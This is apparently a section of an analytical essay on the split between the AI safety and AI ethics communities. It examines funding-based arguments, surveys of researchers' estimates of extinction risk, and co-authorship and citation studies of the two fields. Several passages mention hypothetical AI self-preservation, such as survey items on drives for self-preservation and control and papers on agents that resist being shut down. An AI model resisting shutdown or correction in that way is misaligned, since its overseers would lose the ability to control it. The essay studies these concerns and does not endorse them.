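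A finding of no danger, by contrast, is almost as reliable from the interested source as from the independent one. The independent source clears 20 dangerous systems and 810 harmless ones, so a system it clears has a 2.4 per cent chance of being dangerous. The interested source clears 10 dangerous systems and 360 harmless ones, so the chance is 2.7 per cent. The chances are similar because a source inclined to warn rarely clears a dangerous system. A report that goes against its funder's interest therefore deserves almost full weight.

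The number of teams in RAND's study matters more than its funding. If an experiment this small would miss a real effect half the time and wrongly find one in 10 per cent of harmless cases, a finding of no effect lowers the estimated chance of a real effect from 10 per cent to only about 6 per cent.

The arithmetic also limits how far a reader can discount a warning. If a source would warn whatever the facts were, its warnings would tell the reader nothing, and the reader's estimate would stay at 10 per cent. Lowering it to zero because of the source's funding would be the genetic fallacy again.

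All of this assumes the reader has only the source's verdict to go on. The source's habits matter much less once the reader can check the argument, just as someone who has worked through a proof needn't ask who paid the mathematician. Kapoor and colleagues found the flaw in the bioweapon study by reading it, and anyone can likewise count RAND's teams.

Research on bioweapons is harder to check than most research. Mouton and colleagues left out details that might help an attacker and didn't name the two chatbots, so readers have to trust the experts' scores. The source of funding therefore matters more here than it would in a paper on biased hiring software, and "gifts from RAND supporters" is too vague a disclosure. A funder can also influence a field without biasing any study, by paying for research on some questions and not others. If philanthropists pay for ten experiments on chatbots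 and pathogens and none on chatbots and air strikes, the public will get a lopsided picture even if all ten are honest. Khlaaf and colleagues complain of roughly that imbalance, which discounting individual findings would not correct.

### The same argument from investors and the right

Conservatives, like the ethics camp, also argue from funding. When the government appointed the safety researcher Paul Christiano to its new AI safety institute in April 2024, The Federalist (2024), a conservative magazine, called it part of a "broader infiltration of hardcore Effective Altruism ideologues". It pointed to Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy and who had spent over $50 million to help elect Biden. That year the Republican senator Ted Cruz complained to federal agencies that outside fellows might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders "and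 not the American people", according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. This is very close to Stretton's objection, apart from the party label.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He meant that the company frightens governments into passing rules that suit it and hurt start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who called the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI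 safety concerns*, considered Sacks's theory convenient for people who want AI to go faster.

Dismissing the danger is also convenient for investors, so by the arithmetic above, an investor's assurance that it is invented should move readers about as little as a safety lobbyist's warning that it is real. A warning from Sacks should move them much more, because it would go against his interests as an investor.

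A month later Sacks extended the charge to public opinion, claiming that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured (Fortune, 2025). He relied on the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented hundreds of groups that want strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried.

In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt also collects old forum posts to argue that the movement's leaders cared about AI from the start and used global poverty to attract recruits. In a 2013 post, Yudkowsky wrote that the rest of effective altruism mattered only because it drew people towards "the actual plot". If Weiss-Blatt is right, people who joined to buy malaria nets have reason to complain. But her evidence undermines Sacks's accusation of regulatory capture, because it shows people worrying about AI in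 private years before Anthropic existed, and keeping quiet because the worry made them look strange.

The left makes the argument too, against both sides of the dispute. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused effective altruist think tanks of using their access to the Biden White House to promote an AI arms race. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) reported that the Searchlight Institute, which urges Democrats to regulate AI lightly and to defend data centres, had a major donor with a stake in the chip designer Nvidia on its undisclosed board.

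| Who argues from funding | Whose money | What they oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Critics in Politico's 2023 story | Open Philanthropy | Putting long-term risks ahead of immediate rules for technology companies |
| The Federalist, 2024 | Moskovitz | Government restrictions that it traces to fear of extinction |
| Sacks, 2025 | Anthropic and effective altruist donors | Safety warnings and state regulation of AI |
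| Jacobin, 2024 | Effective altruist think tanks | Treating AI as an arms race with China |
| Jacobin, 2026 | An investor in Nvidia | The case for looser rules and more data centres |

The critics in the first three rows draw opposite conclusions about overlapping groups of donors. Politico's critics feared that Open Philanthropy would save technology companies from regulation, while Sacks blamed much the same network for imposing it. They can't both have worked out which risks to reject from facts about the money. More likely, they had their views on regulation first and then used the funding as an argument, as the selection explanation predicts. Sacks is not an ally of the ethics camp either, since a campaign against state regulation of AI would also threaten rules on discrimination and surveillance.

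The Trump administration's position on AI oversight has shifted since then, without any change in who funds whom. Fortune (2026) reported in early May that the administration was taking up kinds of oversight it had previously rejected. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about two weeks later Sacks, who had left his post by then, and Mark Zuckerberg helped persuade Trump not to sign an executive order on AI. Much of Trump's movement wanted AI regulated, and this time the billionaires were lobbying against regulation.

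## Surveys of AI researchers and the dispute over who ran them

Critics have also objected to opinion surveys because of who funded them. In January 2024, headlines said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran partly with Open Philanthropy's money. Some researchers objected to the funding and some to the questions. People who doubt the risk can now cite a later report by a team at University College London that only about 3 per cent of researchers name existential risk as their main worry.

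Neither team surveyed AI ethics scholars as a group, so their results cannot show why those scholars dismiss the warning. The surveys do show how common the fear of extinction is among AI researchers in general, and what else researchers with that fear tend to believe.

### Belief and priority

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. The most common version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, and the mean was 16.2 per cent because some people gave very high figures.

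For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. They placed 3.4 per cent of the answers, from roughly 125 people, in the category for existential risk.

| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
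| Dates | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 20 June to 22 July 2024 |
| People invited | 2022 authors at six AI conferences and journals (18,459 working addresses) | 99,516 randomly chosen authors of AI papers on a preprint server, 2020 to early 2024 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | 15% | 7.6% counting everyone who started, 4.3% counting the responses analysed |
| Payment | $50 | None |
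| Asked for | A probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | The one thing that worries you most |
| Main result | Half gave 5% or more | 3.4% named existential risk |

Suppose a researcher called Ana writes software that reads medical scans. She is almost certain that deepfakes will disrupt an election in her country within a few years. When pressed for a number, she gives a 5 per cent chance that AI eventually destroys humanity. AI Impacts would count Ana among the half who gave 5 per cent or more, while UCL would record her concern as misinformation. If every researcher were like Ana, the median in the AI Impacts survey would still be 5 per cent, and nobody in the UCL survey would have named existential risk.

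So the two results don't contradict each other. But the UCL result is a reason to wonder how seriously people mean their 5 per cent, since anyone who really believed there was a one in twenty chance of everybody dying might be expected to mention it when asked for their greatest worry. Perhaps Ana thinks extinction is a long way off and she can do nothing about it. Or perhaps by "5 per cent" she just means that it's unlikely but she can't rule it out.

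Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in their own sample. They summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would do literally what people tell it to do, which may not be what they want. Fifty-four per cent of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not in general think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

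The 3.4 per cent also looks less remarkable beside the other answers, because almost every answer to an open question about a single worry gets a small share. Only 4.5 per cent of the UCL answers mentioned bias, which is probably the ethics camp's best-known concern. That is about 40 more people than mentioned existential risk. Privacy got 4.0 per cent, inequality 3.8 and damage to the environment 1.3. If this survey showed that researchers don't care much about extinction, it would also show that they don't care much about discrimination.

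Each percentage also depends on how finely the coders divided the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues kept separate categories for alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0), unspecified fears about safety (1.6) and human disempowerment (1.0). Together with existential risk, these add up to 12 per cent, or less if some answers fell into more than one category. That would put them ahead of malicious use, the largest single category at 10.6 per cent. The total is an upper limit, since someone who worries about alignment may be thinking of a badly designed credit score. But O'Donovan and colleagues did combine other categories, adding malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use to get nearly 25 per cent.

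*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which 272 experts picked from a list of 24 risks the three that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5), disinformation (22.1), and a tie between dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 each). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have got 12.5 per cent, so even the top risk was picked only about twice as often as it would have been by chance. The leading answers include typical concerns of both camps. The five-year limit also discourages people from naming extinction if they expect it later or not at all.

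### The objections to AI Impacts

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts had taken money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers suspected the effective altruism movement of influencing the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work David Sacks later relied on, told the magazine that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting effective altruists set the agenda for AI.

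The AI researchers the magazine quoted by name had other complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that respondents had to assume for some of them that a machine able to outperform people at every task would one day exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas serve as a smokescreen for more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", pointed out that AI Impacts had not included the main conferences on AI ethics. She had ignored her own invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from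 strangers asking her to do more work.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that she could "denounce EA or something", but that she had also written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. She gave a longer answer in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025, writing that money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so she had little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to paying respondents $50 each, so that people with no interest in the subject would answer too. She argued that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing a bias and then reintroduce it to thank the funders.

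The point about payments is good, because payments clearly work against the bias the critics suspect. The point about easy money is weaker, because donors can influence a field just by paying for some questions and not others, as with the research on bioweapons, and nobody had to persuade AI Impacts to ask about extinction.

In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) clearly name Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as their funders, and they thank William MacAskill, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn for help with the research. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, was the journal's associate editor for the paper. The funding did not lead her to reject it, though an editor can publish a paper without agreeing with it.

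### If nobody knew who had paid

We can test how much these criticisms depend on the source by imagining that AI Impacts had published the same survey anonymously.

| Objection | Would it still stand? | How much it affects the result |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists paid for the survey | No | Not at all by itself, but it is a reason to check the wording |
| Some questions assume that machines will surpass people (Dietterich) | Yes | Little, since the extinction questions don't assume this |
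| The extinction questions don't explain how AI would kill people (van Erven) | Yes | A good deal, because the answers change with the wording |
| The sample leaves out ethics conferences (Mitchell) | Yes | It would hardly move the median, but it limits whose opinion this is |
| Guesses are no substitute for an analysis of each risk (Dietterich) | Yes | A great deal, for anyone who treats 5 per cent as a forecast |
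| Talk of extinction hides urgent problems (van Erven) | Yes | Not at all, since it concerns the survey's consequences |

Dietterich's first objection applies to a question that every respondent got. Respondents had to suppose that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5 per cent. The three extinction questions did not require that assumption, and their medians were 5, 5 and 10 per cent.

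The 10 per cent figure came from the version that mentioned humans' inability to control advanced AI. Van Erven's objection is strongest here, though the results don't quite support his suspicion. Losing control is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more probable than destruction by AI in general. But respondents who read about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4 per cent, against 16.2 per cent for the general question. Respondents were randomly assigned a version, and with 661 people in one group and 1,321 in the other, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The answers are therefore as unreliable as van Erven says, but they were higher when the question specified more of a mechanism.

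Grace and colleagues cite an even worse example from another team's experiment, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on whether they had first seen the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that her respondents would be so easily swayed, but she agrees with Dietterich that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. In her view they are still useful, because many people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even rough estimates are enough to show that this is false.

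AI Impacts reports that the 45th percentile of the answers to the extinction questions was also 5 per cent, so the median would have stayed at 5 per cent even if the survey had included another 278 people from ethics conferences, a tenth of the original sample, and all of them had answered zero. Mitchell is still right that "AI researchers" is a misleading name for a group that leaves her field out. The UCL sample has the same problem. O'Donovan and colleagues chose authors from four categories of the preprint server (artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and language), but not from its category for computers and society, where much of the work on AI ethics appears.

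The people who answered may have been the ones who already worried about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how large this effect can be. Organisers at Harvard put a version of AI Impacts' question to people who had come to an event about existential risk from AI, and the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent. To guard against this effect, AI Impacts mentioned only the future of AI progress in its invitation, and 95 per cent of the people who answered any questions reached the end. When Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impact of machines smarter than people, the median was again 5 per cent. Enthusiasts therefore can't account for the median, though they may have raised the mean.

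The best check on the funder's influence would be for a team with different backers to ask the same question. The UCL team did not, because it thought the question was a poor one. The nearest substitute that Grace and colleagues cite is a 2022 survey by another team, in which 36 per cent of the computational linguists who responded agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The question did not call for a probability estimate.

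AI Impacts has also repeated its own survey. In 2016, long before Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in Congress, the median probability researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes was already 5 per cent. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer, but their median probabilities for extinction did not change. This stability counts against the idea that recent lobbying by effective altruists spread the fear among researchers. It also makes the 5 per cent look more like a stock answer, since most arguments for the danger imply that the risk is greater when there is less time to prepare. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but had not published the results by the time of her reply.

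Grace's 2022 survey provides some evidence on how researchers respond to the source itself. She varied the logos on her invitations, using combinations of Oxford University, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute and AI Impacts, or none. The response rate before reminders was 8 or 9 per cent whichever logos she used. It varied more with the affiliations she listed, and was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with Bostrom's institute. Grace attributes this to chance, though it could also be because some researchers avoided Bostrom's institute. She was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time, so neither explanation has much support. Researchers who ignore a logo when deciding whether to take a survey for $50 might also still consider it when deciding whom to believe.

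### What the UCL team expected

O'Donovan and colleagues had views on the dispute before they started. They work in a department of science and technology studies, one of the fields from which AI ethics grew. In their introduction, they cite Ahmed's study of the safety community for the claim that AI safety has put speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and they describe AI Impacts, which ran earlier surveys, as "an organisation with a focus on existential risk". They present their 3 per cent figure as a corrective to that focus. In Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's main coder goes further and calls the language of existential risk a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" that has become mainstream.

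Karanam also admits that reading and sorting the answers involved subjective judgement, and the most quotable result depends on where the coders drew the line between existential risk and, for example, alignment. A coder who sees concern about extinction as a niche ideology may, in good faith, draw that line more narrowly than a coder at AI Impacts would. A second person could test for this by sorting the same answers without knowing the study's purpose.

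The team reported that its main hypothesis had failed, which counts in its favour. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers' opinions to differ markedly from the British public's, but both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Karanam also concedes that the 3 per cent "doesn't tell the full story", because more people worried about controlling future AI.

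Their advice to policymakers is harder to defend. They recommend work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". A survey of worries can't support this, because the number of people who name a danger first is poor evidence of its size. This objection doesn't depend on knowing anything about the department.

In her reply, Grace objected mainly to the UCL team's methods. She put its response rate at 4 per cent, which is correct for the responses it analysed, and complained that it had apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues explain that they kept only completed surveys whose respondents had clicked to consent. They also objected that asking for a probability hides uncertainty and leaves no room for people to describe a risk in their own way. Both teams mention or hint at the other's outlook, but most of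 their criticisms would apply whoever had run the surveys.

### Who worries about extinction

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, without defining it. Fifty-one per cent of researchers agreed and 24 per cent disagreed. Of those who think AGI is inevitable, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who don't. (The two categories separately account for 3.4 and 4.0 per cent of all answers, so the 5 per cent may refer to only one of them.) Hype was the main worry of 2 per cent of those who think AGI is inevitable and 10 per cent of those who don't.

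This fits the content explanation, since people who doubt that anyone will build such a machine see no danger in it and a good deal of danger in claims that it is coming. It also fits the other two. Somebody who distrusts Silicon Valley may disbelieve both its promises and its warnings, and "hype" is partly an accusation against the people responsible for it. Researchers may also have picked up their views of both general intelligence and the risk during their training. But believing that general intelligence is coming is clearly not the same as belonging to the safety camp, because the researchers who think it inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

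Where people worked made less difference. Karanam reports that the share who named existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry. Researchers in firms were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI, and more likely to name hype as their main concern (7 per cent against 4). One might expect the opposite if the warning were mainly a way for companies to advertise their products. But employees don't write their companies' publicity, so these results don't rule out that executives use the warning as advertising.

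In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) examined whether differences in what researchers know explain their disagreement. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 experts responded, about 10 per cent. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, and then how far they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

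The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the prediction that advanced systems with quite different goals will pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Among those who knew scalable oversight (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) well or fairly well, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

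The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Some of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who made up 9.3 per cent of the sample, or about ten people. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. The average scores Field gives for them are all multiples of one seventh, so those averages probably rest on only seven people. A few respondents who know all the vocabulary and are nearly all worried can produce a good part of a weak correlation, even if knowledge and worry are unrelated among everyone else.

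It is also unclear whether familiarity with safety ideas or worry about AI came first. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to read about it, and those who join a safety fellowship acquire both its vocabulary and its social circle. Experts can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Only 21 per cent of the experts Field surveyed knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is very close to what the term means. And 41 per cent had little or no familiarity with Markov random fields, a standard topic in machine learning, but nobody would take that as the reason for their opinions.

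Field also ran a small experiment that bears on his theory, randomly assigning each expert to read one of four short texts: an excerpt by Russell, Bill Joy's old warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary WIRED news article that did not mention existential risk. If scepticism came mainly from ignorance, the first three should have made people noticeably more worried than the last. They moved opinions only slightly, and Field could not establish that they had any effect. Readers found Russell's text the most persuasive, perhaps because he is an eminent computer scientist or because he argued better.

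This fits the selection explanation better than Field's own. If people's views depend on a general picture of what AI is, a few pages will not change them, whoever wrote them. Field found two such pictures, one of AI as a tool that people control and one of AI as an agent that may escape control. But a few minutes' reading is a weak test. Only 87 people reached the questions that followed, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

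Field's two pictures also leave out many people in between. Seventy-seven per cent of his experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. One expert thought the most pressing danger was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a catastrophic risk that would also fit the ethics camp's concerns.

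Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) found mixed views in a larger survey of 2,352 AI scientists, which had a response rate of about 8 per cent. They used a statistical method to group respondents by their pattern of answers. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group, 40.9 per cent, was ambivalent, meaning that it saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 20.6 per cent were positive and 9.5 per cent were sceptical. Bao and colleagues also studied how these patterns relate to political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news consumption. A test of the selection explanation needs such information, because people usually have a political outlook before they have an opinion about AI, but AI Impacts and the UCL team collected little of it.

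AI Impacts' figures limit how far researchers in general can be divided into a camp that fears extinction and neglects present harms and a camp that does the reverse. Of the respondents who got the question, 86 per cent thought that the spread of false information deserves substantial or extreme concern, and 71 per cent thought the same of AI worsening economic inequality. In the full sample, 58 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction at 5 per cent or more. At least 44 per cent of researchers must therefore have both given such an outcome that chance and thought false information deserves this level of concern. For inequality, the overlap must be at least 29 per cent.

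These minimums don't establish that the two kinds of concern rise together. If they were unrelated, about 50 per cent of respondents would both worry about false information and give extinction at least a 5 per cent chance, so only a higher figure would show a positive link. AI Impacts has published its anonymised data, so anyone can calculate the actual overlap. The UCL survey contains one hint of a link. Researchers who think general intelligence is inevitable were more likely than those who disagree to name existential risk, and also more likely to name privacy (5 per cent to 2), although each person was asked for only one worry.

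## What the research papers of the two fields show

Papers show whom researchers work with and whether they discuss the other camp without being prompted by a survey. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship in the two fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined how papers in each field treat the other. Both teams found a wide gap and would like to close it. But specialists in any two subjects mostly work apart, and neither team tested whether distrust causes this gap.

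### Sorting 6,442 papers by keyword

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences cover machine learning or language processing in general, two (FAccT and AIES) cover AI ethics, and one covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 keywords for safety, such as "reward hacking" and "shutdown problem", and 102 for ethics, such as "algorithmic bias" and "facial recognition". They kept a paper if it matched at least one keyword and a language model then classified its main topic as safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

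The same keywords were used to label each paper. A paper's score was its number of safety matches divided by its total matches, so a paper with three safety matches and one ethics match scored 0.75. Papers that scored 1 were labelled pure safety (44.6 per cent), those that scored 0 pure ethics (45.9 per cent), and the rest mixed (9.5 per cent). Each author's score was calculated in the same way from all their papers together.

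Roytburg and Miller measured homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, among safety and ethics researchers. They defined it as the share of co-author pairs in which both people belong to the same group. After dropping everyone who had only one paper in the sample, they were left with 4,564 authors and found a homophily of 83.1 per cent. They concluded that over four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

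This can't be right, because 51 per cent of those 4,564 authors are mixed. Under the labelling rule, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author also could not have written a paper together, since it would have to score both 1 and 0. If Roytburg and Miller had counted only the pure authors, homophily would have been 100 per cent however friendly the two camps were.

Roytburg and Miller apparently put every mixed author in one camp or the other, presumably the one with more keyword matches, though they don't describe this step. Of the ties that involve a safety author, 73.5 per cent lead to another safety author, and the corresponding figure for ethics is 68.2 per cent. If 169 of every 1,000 ties cross between the camps, these percentages imply 469 ties within safety and 362 within ethics. The three numbers add up to 1,000, which leaves no ties for a third group. The 83.1 per cent therefore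 measures how often people who lean towards one field write with others who lean the same way.

### How far apart the authors are

If authors chose their collaborators without regard to camp, about 51 per cent of ties would be between members of the same camp. Roytburg and Miller compared the actual share with the shares they got by shuffling the camp labels among authors at random, and the actual share was much higher.

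But their test does not account for a bias in the labels. Two people who write a paper together both get that paper's score, so the paper that links them also makes them more likely to land on the same side. Suppose every author had two papers and a coin toss decided each paper's topic. Each of two co-authors would have a 75 per cent chance of landing on the side of their joint paper (if another toss settled even splits), and they would match 62.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. Labelling each author only from papers that the pair did not write together would avoid this. It would also help to know the homophily of other specialities. People who work on machine translation probably seldom write with people who work on robot navigation, and this is not considered a schism.

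The figure of 51 per cent for mixed authors is also rough, because one stray keyword match is enough to count an author as mixed. The safety keywords include "testing" and "honesty", and the ethics keywords include "transparency" and "copyright". Comparing the figure with chance is more informative. Someone with two papers who picked both topics at random from the sample would have a 59 per cent chance of counting as mixed, and someone with more papers would have a higher chance. Researchers do specialise, then, but about half of those who published more than once touched on both fields.

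Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps from one author to another through shared papers. The table gives the share of author pairs that are within reach.

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

If the camp labels were assigned at random, 21.5 per cent of the cross-camp pairs would be within five steps, so the gap is real. But within five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a given safety author than another ethics author. Ahmed and colleagues had described a close-knit safety community without studying the ethics camp in the same depth. These figures suggest that the ethics camp is more loosely connected than the safety camp, at least at these conferences. That makes it a little harder to believe that its members reject the extinction warning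 out of loyalty to a tight circle, although loyalty can spread without joint papers.

The safety camp may not be very unified either. *What holds AI safety together?*, a post by social science PhD students, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers and describes the camp as "less like a unified field and more like a trading zone" between institutions. A small group of researchers with several affiliations holds that network together.

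Roytburg and Miller similarly found that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths from one camp to the other, which they take as a sign that the connection is fragile. However, the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of the concentration arises because a few prolific people connect most of the network, whichever way it is divided.

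The sample also contains few of the critics whose motives are in question. FAccT and AIES supplied only 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. Most of the rest came from technical conferences, where work on ethics often measures gender bias in language models. Gebru and Torres published their TESCREAL paper in a journal, so it isn't in the sample. A list of co-authors also can't show whether anyone accepts or rejects a warning.

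### Four ways to treat the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to that question because they examined what researchers wrote. Their sample has 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and the figures here are from the October 2026 version. A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Borrowing a technique from the other field does not count as engagement. Integration measures how far the paper treats the concerns of both fields as parts of one problem. Each paper falls into one of four modes, depending on whether it scores high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2) on each scale.

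| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's example of coexistence is a project that let members of the public deliberate on how a language model should behave. The researchers used a safety method for a purpose the ethics camp would like, but didn't discuss the dispute. A 2020 paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone is an example of bridging. They argued that dividing AI risks into near-term and long-term was itself "fuelling conflict".

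Overall, 95.4 per cent of the papers fall under disengagement. A paper needs only low scores to qualify, and for most researchers these reflect the topic they study, not a deliberate refusal to engage. Someone who tests whether a ranking algorithm is fair has no need to mention runaway AI. Much of the safety half also has little to do with the dispute over catastrophic risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned each paper up to three types of risk, and the most common in the safety half was "suboptimal modeling choices", with 282 papers. They labelled only 37 papers with AI that improves itself and 34 with agents that resist being shut down.

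Hostility is better measured by leaving out papers that never mention the other field, which make up 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers. Among those that do mention it, only 5.5 per cent of ethics papers and 0.9 per cent of safety papers are confrontational. The difference between the fields is real, but it may partly reflect the kinds of papers their researchers publish. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took many of the safety papers from 35 laboratories and institutes, including Google DeepMind and Meta, whose engineers seldom write polemics.

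### How reliable the sorting is

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model by scoring 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when coders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa is strict when one answer is very common. If two coders each call 90 out of 100 papers disengaged, they would agree on about 82 by chance, so agreeing on 91 gives a kappa of only 0.5.

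Initial agreement was mediocre, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. This raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures aren't independent evidence that the model was right, because its reasons had influenced the human scores.

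Small errors also matter for the rare modes. Only 32 papers are confrontational, 26 from ethics and 6 from safety. If just 1 per cent of the papers that the model filed as disengaged were actually confrontational, that would add about 34 papers, and a random sample of 100 could easily miss an error of that size. The true share of confrontational papers could therefore be perhaps twice as high, though still small.

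A second analysis covered the 163 papers in the three rare modes. Another language model listed the main risks and remedies that each paper discusses and recorded the paper's stance on each. Of the 1,254 stances, 70.9 per cent endorse the risk or remedy, 26.3 per cent qualify it, 1.4 per cent only describe it and 1.4 per cent contest it. The count includes risks and remedies from the paper's own field, so an ethics paper that calls algorithmic bias a serious problem adds to the endorsements. The high share of endorsements therefore does not show that researchers who engage with the other camp mostly agree with it.

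It is also odd that only 17 items are contested, when 32 papers supposedly reject the other field's framing. Either the model recorded many rejections as qualifications, or many of the papers labelled confrontational are milder than that. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that nobody checked this coding independently.

### What the confrontational papers attack

The coding can't show how often these papers attack the source of a warning, because the model's instructions covered positions on risks and remedies, not remarks about people. Even among these 32 papers, only 5 deal centrally with catastrophic or existential risk. Twelve discuss how to align AI with human values, and ten discuss misleading claims about what AI can do. Such claims are a much rarer subject in the other two modes, at 10 per cent of bridging papers and 6 per cent of coexistence papers.

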